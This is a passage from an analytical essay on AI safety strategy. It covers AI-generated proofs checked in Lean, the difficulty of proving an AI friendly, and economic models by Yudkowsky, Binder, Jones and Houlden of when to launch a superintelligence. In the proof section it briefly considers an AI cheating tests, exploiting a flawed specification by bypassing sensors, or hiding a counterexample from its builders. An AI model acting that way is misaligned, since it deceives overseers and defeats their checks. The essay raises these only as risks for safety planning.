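On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They contain 372 families of results from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed a fixed procedure and took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reportedly spent millions of dollars on a large group of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

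Finding a proof can be cheap. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that solved long-standing problems or made substantial progress on them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten would cost about $2,000 at its own prices.

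Many of the October results still need checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has translated about 42% of the main ones into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that single agents solved problems in one attempt as unverified until other people can use the model. His doubt is about how the model produced the results, so it matters much less for a proof that Lean has checked, which is valid however the model found it.

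AI-written proofs are also attractive for safety because a builder has to trust only the small program that checks a proof, not the AI that writes it. In principle, even a hostile AI could do useful work this way. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof must cover every case. Proofs on the scale of seL4's might take days instead of twenty person-years, and builders could repeat them each time they changed the program.

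But a proof checker can't check whether the theorem was the right one to prove. Lean will reject a proof that contains a sign error, but if the error is in the specification, so that the AI must keep some danger above a limit instead of below it, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. OpenAI's model also had the advantage of working on problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, some of them many decades ago. Nobody has stated friendliness precisely enough for a model to try to prove it.

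AI could still help with the specification. Ammann's programme is developing tools that use AI to help people express their goals and then look for hidden assumptions and missed cases. People can often recognise a counterexample they would never have thought of. If an AI pointed out that the waterworks could satisfy its specification by bypassing the sensors, the builders would see the problem at once. But an AI that finds no counterexample may have missed one or may be hiding one, and there is no equivalent of Lean for telling which. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and she acknowledges that the value of AI help depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

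World models are somewhat easier to test, because people can compare their predictions with what happens. AI could build many detailed models and discard those that don't fit the data, and Ammann's programme also plans monitors to raise an alarm when a running system's observations stop matching its model. Such testing works best for systems whose behaviour stays much the same over time. A superintelligence might create situations for which there is no data, and an alarm might come too late. For subjects such as climate and economics, the programme expects that it may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

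Faster proof search doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either, because Löb's theorem shows that certain proofs don't exist in a given system. AI might discover a better theory of self-trust, as it has discovered other mathematics, but someone would first have to decide what such a theory should achieve.

Suppose a proof of friendliness requires an adequate specification, an adequate world model and a feasible way to prove that the AI meets the specification in that model, and that each has an independent 50% chance of being possible. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If AI made the proof step certain to succeed, the chance would double to 25%, but raising it further would require progress on the specification or the world model. Systems that do empirical alignment research might provide some of that progress, though they would test how AIs behave, not prove it.

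### The chance that a proof can be found

No proof of friendliness was found between 2000 and 2026, but few of those years involved a serious attempt. Most of the time, a handful of people were working on the foundations, and nobody was trying to write the proof itself. Suppose a proof was as likely as not to exist in 2000, and that each year of serious search had a 5% chance of finding it if it did. The simplest calculation counts all 26 years as serious search, which lowers the chance that a proof exists to about 21%. If the work done was worth only five years of serious search, the chance is still about 44%.

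That more forgiving reading helps the case for waiting less than it seems to. If 26 years produced only five years' worth of searching, the search has run at about a fifth of the assumed speed, and a year of waiting is worth correspondingly less. The table applies the earlier rule for when to give up, with the same 3.2% yearly chance of losing everything and a 95% chance of success after a proof.

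| Reading of the record | Chance that a proof exists | Chance of finding it in the next year | Waiting is worthwhile if an unproven AI's chance of being friendly is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 50% | 2.5% | 42% |
| 26 full years of searching | 21% | 1.1% | 24% |
| Five years' worth, same pace from now on | 44% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Five years' worth, full pace from now on | 44% | 2.2% | 39% |

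Under any of these readings, someone who gives an unproven AI only a 1% chance of being friendly, as the Institute's most pessimistic supporters did, should still wait. Someone who gives it a 30% chance should wait only if the search is about to become much faster. AI-written proofs are the best reason to expect that, but so far they have sped up only the proving, and the main obstacles have mostly been the specification and the world model.

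A proof could also be less reassuring if proofs become easier to produce. The table's 95% chance of success after a proof assumes that builders launch only when the specification and the model are very good. If builders can prove almost anything they manage to write down, they may be tempted to launch an AI that has been proven to meet a weaker specification. If this lowered the chance of success after a proof to 60%, then even with the search at full pace, waiting would be worthwhile only if an unproven AI had less than about a 24% chance of being friendly.

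## Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that slower growth helps

A rival can overtake a careful project that waits alone, but slower growth across the whole economy would delay the rival too. Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether a world growing by 1% a year was more likely than one growing by 4% to get friendly AI (FAI) before unfriendly AI. He tentatively thought it was, but he disliked the conclusion. He had grown up believing that economic growth makes an enormous difference to people's lives, and he still believed this for any future without a race between the two kinds of AI.

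Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should help economic growth along when the chance came up. He didn't want anyone to slow the economy on purpose, which he thought risky and unlikely to have much effect. He had some ideas for raising growth, such as a network of self-driving electric cars, but was reluctant to publish them because they might work.

### Research that has to happen in order

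Yudkowsky expected economic growth to bring unfriendly AI forward by more than it sped up work on friendliness. Growth pays for more researchers and computers in both fields, but he thought friendliness was mostly a serial problem, in which each idea depends on the one before, so a hundred teams may solve it little sooner than one. The main obstacle, in his view, was developing a theory of how an AI could keep its goals while improving itself, followed by the problem of giving it the right goals. Work on unfriendly AI gains more from extra teams, because they can try many ways of training an AI at the same time and only one has to succeed. He thought people could put together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces, and, as he had argued in 2001, that extra computing power would help them more than it helped people working on friendliness. He would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due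 in 2055 instead of 2035.

A richer world would also have more money for charity and more geniuses, and might learn sooner how to make people more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that each of these would speed up unfriendly AI as well, so it is a mistake to count only how they help friendliness.

A small model makes the argument easier to check. It is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky gave no formula. Suppose growth multiplies the resources of both fields by $g$, which speeds up AI development by a factor of $g^a$ and safety research by $g^b$. If AI would otherwise arrive in $T_0$ years, it now arrives in $T_0/g^a$ years. The safety work done by then, measured in years' worth at the old pace, is

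$$g^b \times \frac{T_0}{g^a} = T_0\,g^{\,b-a}$$

If doubling resources makes AI development twice as fast ($a=1$) but safety research only $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast ($b=\tfrac12$), safety researchers have half the time and get about 29% less done. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, growth does not change the amount of safety work done.

The table applies this to the running example, with its background hazard but no rival. AI arrives in twenty years without the extra growth and in ten with it. In either case, its builders use whatever safety work exists when it arrives.

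| Case | Safety work by the deadline | Risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra growth | 20 years' worth | 6% | 90% |
| Doubled resources, $b=0$ | 10 years' worth | 17% | 81% |
| Doubled resources, $b=0.5$ | 14 years' worth | 11% | 87% |
| Doubled resources, $b=0.8$ | 17 years' worth | 8% | 90% |
| Doubled resources, $b=1$ | 20 years' worth | 6% | 92% |

Fast growth breaks even at $b=0.8$, not at $b=1$, because it also halves the time in which something else could go wrong.

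Ordinary differences in growth have a smaller effect than a sudden doubling. If AI would take 40 years to arrive with 1% growth, it would take about 27 years with 4% growth, and with $b$ at one half, 18% less safety work would be done before it arrived.

Slowing only the progress of computer hardware would do more for safety than slowing everything. If AI development ran at half speed and safety research continued as before, twice as much safety work would be done by the deadline. Halving the resources of both fields would increase the amount of safety work by only 41%. When a commenter asked about a world where computers improved by only 4% or 5% a year, Yudkowsky said it would have a much higher chance of survival. He was much more confident that slower growth in chip speeds was good news than that a recession was.

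Wei Dai had a different reason to prefer slow growth, which applies even if $a$ and $b$ are equal. He imagined that unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and friendly AI needs 2,000, and that the world does ten units a year on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. Unfriendly AI then arrives in 100 years if the economy doesn't grow, and in about 35 if both kinds of work grow by 5% a year. Either way, only 100 of the 2,000 units for friendly AI are done by then, so the world needs something to change the ratio between the two kinds of work, and a slow economy leaves more time for that. If such a change had a 1% chance of happening each year, it would have a 63% chance of happening within 100 years but only about 30% within 35. Growth would have to nearly triple the yearly chance to make the two equal.

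### How likely, and how large

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later led alignment work at OpenAI, thought the effect was real only if five claims were all true. He gave none of them more than a 50% chance, and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered with his own odds, merging two of the claims because he thought they were the same.

| Claim | Yudkowsky's odds in favour |
|---|---|
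| The long-run future depends mostly on whether AI is friendly | 5 to 1, or 10 to 1 |
| This will be decided quite soon, and relevant work has started | None given, as he thought it made no difference |
| Friendliness depends on a theory of stable goals, which is hard mainly because its insights must come in order | Between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 |
| A little more growth now has a noticeable effect on AI work | 10 to 1 or better |

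Multiplying these odds gives the argument a chance of about 50% to 66%. Yudkowsky also objected to the list itself, because anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking it into enough steps, and someone could have done this to the Moon landing. Christiano replied that growth could affect the future in many ways, and that a claim about one particular way really is less likely to be true than a claim about all of them.

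Another participant, Chris Hallquist, looked through the psychological research on this. People do give a higher probability to "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to "natural causes", even though the two mean the same thing. But most of the experiments he found used lists of alternatives, whereas Christiano's list was of requirements, so they didn't settle the question.

Christiano also thought the effect was tiny. He guessed that, if the argument were right, one year with 1% higher productivity would make the future 0.002% worse, or 20 parts in a million. In the model, with $b$ at one half and twenty years to go, such a year raises the risk at launch by a similar amount, about 32 in a million. Christiano gave the argument a 1% chance of being right, which reduces his estimate to 0.2 in a million, a figure he called ridiculously small.

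By Bostrom's reasoning, though, 0.2 in a million of a billion-year future is 200 years, while a year of 1% higher productivity brings that future forward by less than four days. So the effect is small only compared with growth's other effects on humanity's chances. Christiano thought those other effects were far larger, and that a lower risk of war alone would outweigh this one many times over.

In the running example, the benefit and harm of faster growth roughly cancel. Bringing AI forward by a hundredth of a year avoids about 19 in a million of background hazard, while the expected harm to safety at Yudkowsky's odds is between 16 and 21 in a million. But faster growth would also bring forward the future technologies behind most of the background hazard. If only existing dangers count, at McAleese's 0.003% a year, the benefit falls to about 0.3 in a million, which is far too little to outweigh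 that harm. Christiano's case therefore depends mainly on growth making people handle AI better.

He did expect that, arguing that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do. It speeds up wars and accidents less, and doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters at all. A world that reaches a given level of technology sooner has therefore had fewer wars on the way, and its people have had more education in the same lifespan. They might be more likely to listen to a correct argument that one line of research is safer than another, or to hold back an AI that isn't ready. War and social breakdown would give them other priorities, and they might launch a less safe AI to win. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, made a similar point years later. He wanted AI to arrive in a society with abundance and high trust, and feared that slow growth would make people more cutthroat.

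Yudkowsky doubted that people would become wiser just because they got rich faster. He suggested imagining that people had reached the economy and technology of 2013 by 2003. They would have had ten fewer years to think, and it isn't obvious that they would be better able to deal with AI. He also remarked that history books are full of "jaw-dropping stupidity", and someone asked whether it only looked like stupidity in hindsight. He accepted that the good effects of growth, taken together, might outweigh the harmful one he had identified, and he called this the main weakness in his argument.

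The cause of the slow growth also matters. One commenter pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while speeding up military research. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other factor could outweigh the effect of growth on it. A recession that cut research budgets and an arms race that raised them could produce the same growth figures but have opposite effects on AI.

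### Grace's reply: richer people can do more in sequence

Katja Grace, who writes on the future of AI, thought Yudkowsky had the effect backwards even if the rest of his argument was right. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. The number of AI researchers at any moment needn't change much, but each effectively works for longer before a newcomer takes over and has to learn from scratch. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have done. Research that is hard to divide should benefit most.

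She thought growth felt like time speeding up only to someone who pictured other people working faster and forgot that they themselves would too. For a researcher, it is more like time slowing down, because self-driving cars, and even small improvements such as better coffee cup lids, leave more of the day for thinking.

Suppose a theory would take one person 50 years, careers last 30 years, and a successor needs 5 years to understand what has already been done. The theory then takes 55 years. If growth doubles everyone's productivity, one researcher can finish it in 25 years without a successor, which is 2.2 times as fast. If the same growth only doubles the speed of AI development, there is 10% more progress on the theory by the deadline than there would have been without the growth.

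This works only if growth speeds up the thinking itself. Even if the economy has doubled, a self-driving car might give a theorist who works eight hours a day only two more, which is 25% more thinking. If cheaper computers have also doubled the speed of AI development, the theorist gets 37% less done by the deadline. Grace's point about careers doesn't address Yudkowsky's separate claim that computing power helps unfriendly AI more.

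Christiano thought Grace was right about the direction of the effect but still considered it very small. He distinguished between how many people work at the same time, which growth barely changes, and how many people a project needs in total, which growth reduces. For Yudkowsky to be right, simultaneous work would have to harm serial research several times more than handovers do. Yudkowsky had predicted that Christiano would disagree with Grace. When he heard otherwise, he wondered whether they were all misunderstanding one another, and he didn't reply to Christiano's explanation in the thread.

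### When safety research needs large models

In 2013, safety research at Yudkowsky's institute was mostly mathematics and philosophy, which a handful of people could do with a whiteboard. Much safety research now consists of experiments on large AI models. Researchers train models with deliberate faults to see whether their tests can find the faults, study how models work internally, and try to provoke bad behaviour. Many teams can do this at once, and computing power helps them a great deal. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes AI companies as short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. To the extent that safety teams are in the same position, $b$ is closer to $a$ than Yudkowsky assumed.

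These experiments also require models that are worth studying. Ten more years before 2013 would have given theorists more time, but nobody would have had a large language model to experiment on. For this kind of research, extra time is most useful shortly before the deadline, when researchers have models close to the one they are worried about, but slow growth spreads the extra time over the whole period.

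Yudkowsky's premise may still hold for the rest of the work. If a safe launch requires both experiments and a theory of how goals survive self-improvement, plentiful experiments won't help builders who still lack the theory. The mathematical results OpenAI published in October 2026 show how much an AI can do by working on thousands of problems separately. They are weaker evidence of how quickly an AI could develop a theory in which each problem arises from the answer to the last, though an AI that solved each problem faster would also finish the theory sooner.

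People who work on safety also disagree about the premise. In a 2020 discussion, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, one participant cited Yudkowsky's post to support the premise, while another pointed to a podcast interview in which Christiano appeared to reject it.

The other half of the premise, that AI development is easy to divide, now looks doubtful too. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so much research can usefully be done at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. In AI research, likewise, each step of a training run has to wait for earlier steps, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid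 duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held back progress more than this limit has. That could change once AI does the research and the number of researchers can grow very quickly. Better ways of coordinating AI agents would raise the limit, so he doesn't claim the limit would prevent an intelligence explosion.

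In the model, reaching such a limit lowers $a$. If $a$ fell to 0.5 and $b$ was also 0.5, growth would no longer affect how much safety work was done by the deadline. If $a$ fell to 0.3, doubling both fields' resources would increase that work by about 15%, so slower growth would be bad for safety. But $b$ could also fall, since AI agents working on safety would have to coordinate too.

AIs that do research would weaken Grace's argument too, because it assumed that the number of workers stays roughly the same. Grace (2026), in *AI*, now describes AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which until recently came almost entirely from human brains and was slow to expand. If more money buys more of these AIs, growth adds workers as well as making each one more productive, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Money could also buy AIs that think faster, which would help with serial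 work.

Trammell says people have barely studied how much extra researchers speed up AI development. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Running the same experiment on a safety problem would give a value of $b$ to compare with $a$, but only if the problem is already defined well enough to score.

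## Two models of the best launch date, by Binder and by Jones

Damon Binder's 2021 model and *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), work out which launch date a planner would choose, whereas in the argument about growth the date was a by-product of how fast the economy grew. Binder's planner wants only to maximise humanity's chance of ending up with a friendly superintelligence. Jones's planner also cares how rich people are and how long they live.

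### Risks that build up and risks taken once

Binder weighs state risks, which accumulate during a wait, against transition risks, his term for the step risks in McAleese's report. A climber on a ledge below loose rock runs a state risk every hour she stays there and a transition risk when she climbs down. If it is dark, waiting for morning makes the descent safer but keeps her under the loose rock longer.

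Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. At 0.1% a year, such dangers would add up to about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Launching a superintelligence is a transition risk. The two belong in one calculation because a successful launch of a friendly superintelligence could also end the state risks. Binder points out that other technologies pose the same choice. Geoengineering, for example, might permanently reduce the danger from climate change, but a botched deployment could itself be catastrophic.

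### Binder's rule

Let $a(t) = 1 - r(t)$ be the chance that a launch after $t$ years goes well, and let $S(t)$ be the chance that humanity survives until then. Survival shrinks at the rate of the background hazard, so $S' = -hS$. The chance of success is $P(t) = S(t)\,a(t)$, and it changes at the rate

$$P'(t) = S(t)\,\big[\,a'(t) - h\,a(t)\,\big]$$

This is positive, and waiting is worthwhile, as long as

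$$\frac{a'(t)}{a(t)} > h$$

The builders should therefore wait as long as another year would raise the chance of a good launch by a larger proportion than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. At the start of the running example, a year's work raises the chance of a good launch from 50% to 55%. This is a proportional gain of 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. After 38 years, another year raises the chance of a good launch only from 99.06% to 99.15%, a proportional gain of just under 0.1%, so the builders should launch.

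When the hazard is constant and the risk at launch falls at a steady rate $s$, the rule gives $r^{*} = h/(s+h)$, which is the stopping point in the running example when there is no rival. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives the 38-year wait, with a 0.9% risk at launch and a 95% chance of success overall. A hazard of 1% a year gives a 17-year wait, with an 8.7% risk at launch and a 77% chance of success overall. Binder's illustration also used a hazard of 0.1% a year and a risk that falls by 10% a year. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

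The table shows the best wait for different guesses about both rates, with the risk at launch in brackets. The risk today is 50% throughout.

| Background hazard | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 108 years (0.2%) | 59 years (0.09%) | 31 years (0.04%) |
| 0.1% a year | 64 years (1.9%) | 38 years (0.9%) | 21 years (0.4%) |
| 1% a year | 22 years (16%) | 17 years (8.7%) | 11 years (4.3%) |

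If the hazard rises tenfold, the acceptable risk rises almost tenfold, so a mistake about the hazard has a large effect on the acceptable risk. When safety progress is slower, the builders should wait longer and also accept a more dangerous AI at launch.

Binder also showed that his planner always launches eventually, however dangerous the AI, unless the background hazard falls towards zero. A constant hazard will kill everyone in the end, so even a tiny chance of success is better than none. The best wait is never longer than $\ln(1/a(0))/h$, because launching today succeeds with probability $a(0)$, while a plan to wait $t$ years succeeds with probability at most $e^{-ht}$, the chance of surviving that long. If launching today carries a 50% risk and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the limit is 693 years.

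That conclusion depends on giving no value to life before the launch. Suppose safety research had permanently stalled, and a launch had a one-in-a-million chance of going well. Binder's planner would launch at once, even though humanity could expect about another thousand years without superintelligence at a hazard of 0.1% a year. Few people would make that trade, even if they agreed with Binder about the first few decades.

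### A government that counts its own survival

Most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about humanity's. A government could lose everything in a war that most of humanity survived, so it uses a higher hazard in the calculation. In Binder's example, a government threatened by nuclear war puts its own hazard at 1% a year and launches after 17 years, at a risk of 8.7%. For humanity as a whole, with a hazard of 0.1%, that launch has a 90% chance of success, compared with 95% if the government had waited another 21 years.

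Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could sometimes make things worse, because it might lower the risk enough for the government to launch the AI while the risk was still too high for humanity to launch it.

Suppose the risk is now 12% and a new technique halves it to 6%. The government launches immediately, with a 94% chance of success. Without the technique, it would have waited three years for the risk to fall to 8.7%, if nothing had stopped it, and the chance of success would have been 91%. In that case, publishing the technique helped. Publication does harm only if something would otherwise have stopped the government before it launched. If an agreement due within those three years would have made everyone wait until the risk was 0.9%, the chance of success without the technique would have been 97%. Binder's warning is strongest when such an agreement is close.

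### Other things that change while people wait

Binder's formula contains only safety progress and the background hazard, but both depend on what else happens during the delay. In his report on timelines, McAleese worries, as Christiano does, about war, which could make cooperation on AI harder and lead governments to launch in a hurry. He adds that severe climate change could have a similar effect. Genetic engineering might produce much more intelligent researchers, and McAleese thinks they might speed up safety work more than AI development, because people can build an AI by trial and error, while making it safe takes foresight.

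The cheap computing that worried Yudkowsky in 2001 could also create a "hardware overhang", in which many small groups can build a superintelligence as soon as the first group can. These groups would be harder to monitor, and some could not afford a safety team. Large companies could prevent an overhang by buying the most advanced hardware early, but this would also make AI arrive sooner. McAleese suggests that slower hardware progress might be better, though he expects it to be difficult to achieve.

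The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If AI comes before an even more dangerous biological technology, a friendly AI can help people through the second transition. Ord's figures imply an 8% risk from future technologies this century. If that entire risk came from one invention twenty years from now, in addition to a hazard of 0.1% a year, a launch just before the invention would have a 92% chance of success. A launch after 38 years would have only an 88% chance, since humanity would have to survive the invention first. The builders should therefore cut their wait almost in half and accept a 6% risk at launch. If the invention were only ten years away, they should let it come first, because an AI launched by then would still carry a 17% risk.

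McAleese prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would change the order in which they arrive without losing time for safety research. He recognises that this would take a good deal of international coordination.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In the first of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years $T$ to run an AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, and there is a yearly probability $\delta$ that it kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk come at once. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for ever, and without the AI there is no growth. Expected welfare is proportional to

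$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

where $c_0$ is today's consumption and $u$ measures how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Death counts as zero. The number of people and the rate at which society discounts the future multiply the gains and the losses equally, so neither affects the choice.

The best time to switch the AI off is when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

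Here $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and takes consumption to be about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is about 6. Suppose the AI produces 10% growth with a 1% yearly risk. Running it for another year brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6%, so it is worth running. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and the AI should be stopped when $v$ reaches 10.

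How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption is an equal improvement, and $v$ rises slowly. Society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If $\gamma = 2$, the best run is 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% with a total risk of 4%. If $\gamma = 3$, the best run is 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

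With $\gamma = 2$ and today's consumption set to 1, a year of life has a utility of $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$. The average American already has six of the seven possible units of utility, and infinite wealth would add only the last one. Someone with these preferences should therefore not gamble much for wealth, however much the AI offers.

The results are also very sensitive to $\delta$. With $\gamma = 1$, a yearly risk of 1% would justify running the AI for 40 years. But at 2%, $g/\delta$ falls to 5, which is less than 6, so society should never turn the AI on, even with $\gamma = 1$.

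### When AI also makes people live longer

In the second model, the choice is between adopting an AI permanently and never adopting it. The extinction risk comes once, at adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10%. Jones works out the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

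With $\gamma = 2$, the acceptable risk is 4.9%. An AI that produced infinite consumption immediately would raise it only to 7.1%. But if the AI produced growth of only 10% and halved the death rate, so that life expectancy rose to 200 years, the acceptable risk would be 29%.

Longer life makes such a difference because each added year is worth about as much as the years people already have, while each added dollar is worth less than the one before. The model gives future years less weight because of mortality and a 1% discount rate. Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a life of constant quality worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% chance of losing everything. Extra growth accounts for the remaining four percentage points.

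Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't change mortality, because more is at stake. If AI halves mortality, caring more about them can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every future generation would live longer too. This increase is partly due to the assumption of a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In Jones's simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

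### If the planner can wait

The acceptable risks in the second model are the highest worth taking if the only choice is between launching an AI now and never launching one. At exactly that risk, launching is no better than never launching. Jones says in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply at that point.

It is possible to add the delay to his second model by using the running example's risk. If society launches after $t$ years, expected welfare is

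$$W(t) = \int_0^t e^{-R\tau}\,u(c_\tau)\,d\tau + e^{-Rt}\,\big(1-r(t)\big)\,V(c_t)$$

The first term is the value of life before the launch, when the economy grows by 2% a year. $R$ is the combined rate of discounting and mortality, 2% a year, and $V$ is the value of the future with a safe AI. The table compares the acceptable risk in Jones's now-or-never choice with the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. It assumes that the AI raises growth to 10% and that there is no rival.

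| $\gamma$ | Effect of AI on mortality | Acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | None | 35% | 21 years | 5.5% |
| 1.01 | Halved | 57% | 16 years | 8.8% |
| 2 | None | 4.9% | 41 years | 0.7% |
| 2 | Halved | 29% | 22 years | 4.8% |
| 3 | None | 1.9% | 62 years | 0.08% |
| 3 | Halved | 26.5% | 23 years | 4.3% |

In the second row, the acceptable risk is above the running example's 50%, so a society that had to choose now or never should launch today, but one that can wait should wait 16 years. With $\gamma = 2$ and halved mortality, the risk falls to the now-or-never limit after about five years, but waiting until year 22 raises expected welfare by about a fifth. The calculation counts the benefits of AI lost by people who die in the meantime. That loss is much smaller than the loss from launching an AI with a 29% chance of killing everyone,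 provided that safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year.

### Houlden's pauses

Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, had already added a pause to Jones's first model. He began by letting the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, so the choice is no longer between AI and stagnation. With $\gamma$ close to 1, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In some other cases, it is no longer worth turning the AI on at all.

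He then asked whether society should pause for six months before turning on an AI that produces 30% growth with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He assumed the pause would lower the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The smaller improvement is close to the running example's rate of progress, since two such pauses would lower the risk by just under a tenth. The pause raised welfare only when extra consumption lost its value slowly and either society discounted the future lightly or the pause brought the larger improvement. The biggest gain was 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses were around 0.4%.

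When Houlden let society choose the length of the pause, his original results gave a best pause of 5 or 13 years in some cases and zero in many others. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which searched only plans close to its starting point and so could miss a much longer pause that was better. With the error corrected, a pause is best in some of the cases where the original results showed none. The post still includes the original table, but its zeros are not good evidence against pausing.

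Houlden also shows that the two models connect, because Binder's background hazard works like a discount rate. A 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect as discounting the future by 1% a year, since in both cases next year counts for 99% as much as this one. Someone who discounts the future for any other reason will want an earlier launch than Binder's planner and will accept a higher risk.

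The improvement during a pause is an assumption. Houlden notes that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer and that society would also have to pay for safety research. A pause might also reveal whether the AI is dangerous. His model leaves out this possibility, although the information could be valuable because extinction is irreversible.

### Guessed hazards and sudden progress

Jones calls his values for the yearly risk "completely made up" and presents his models as a way to see what the answer depends on. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the version he published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, addresses the same question. Later work shifts towards how much society should spend on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society invests far too little in safety even when the value of extra consumption falls as slowly as it does with $\gamma = 1$, the case in which Jones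 found large gambles acceptable. Its framework can't determine the best rate of growth, so it doesn't give a better launch date.

In a follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI. He starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and supposes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight. The best share averages more than 8% across many combinations of assumptions.

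Jones's model suggests that the running example's rate of safety progress may be too high. In the model's central case, spending nearly a sixth of GDP for ten years lowers the risk by only about a third, from 1% to 0.67%. In the running example, the risk falls by 65% over ten years without any spending. Neither rate was measured, though, and a dollar or a year might reduce a large, barely studied risk far more than a small one.

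Steady progress is also a convenient assumption. Binder notes that his test compares only nearby dates, so waiting another year can look useless even when a longer wait would be worthwhile. Suppose the risk stays at 50% for ten years, until researchers make a breakthrough that lowers it to 5%. For the first nine years, waiting one more year doesn't reduce the risk, so a builder who looks only one year ahead would launch. But with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting the full ten years raises the chance of success from 50% to 94%. The builder therefore has to forecast the breakthrough, which is much harder than estimating this year's progress.

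*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares ten versions of how safety research might work instead of relying on one rate. In one version, the yield of safety research triples as AI takes off, which would make a year of pause worth more late than early. The paper also examines a twelve-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. In Binder's model, such a pause would only add to the background hazard.

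### More than one decision-maker

People who agree on every probability may still disagree about how long to run the AI. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they should be willing to accept more risk. With $\gamma = 2$ and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should never want the AI turned on, but someone who consumes half as much should want it to run for more than five years, which has about a 10% chance of killing everyone. A planner who maximises total welfare has to weigh all these preferences, while a real government might consider only those of its own citizens.

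Both models also assume that nobody else can launch. At a background hazard of 0.1%, adding the running example's 3% yearly chance of a rival launch shortens the best wait from 38 years to about eight. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader pauses alone to work on safety, it can wait at most about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, whether AI would take 18 months or three years to take off at full speed. That limit depends heavily on the paper's assumption that the follower needs about a year to catch up. But even if catching up took ten times as long, the leader could not wait alone for the 16 to 62 years that are best in the extended version of Jones's model.

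## A long halt or a year or two: the proposals of 2025 and 2026

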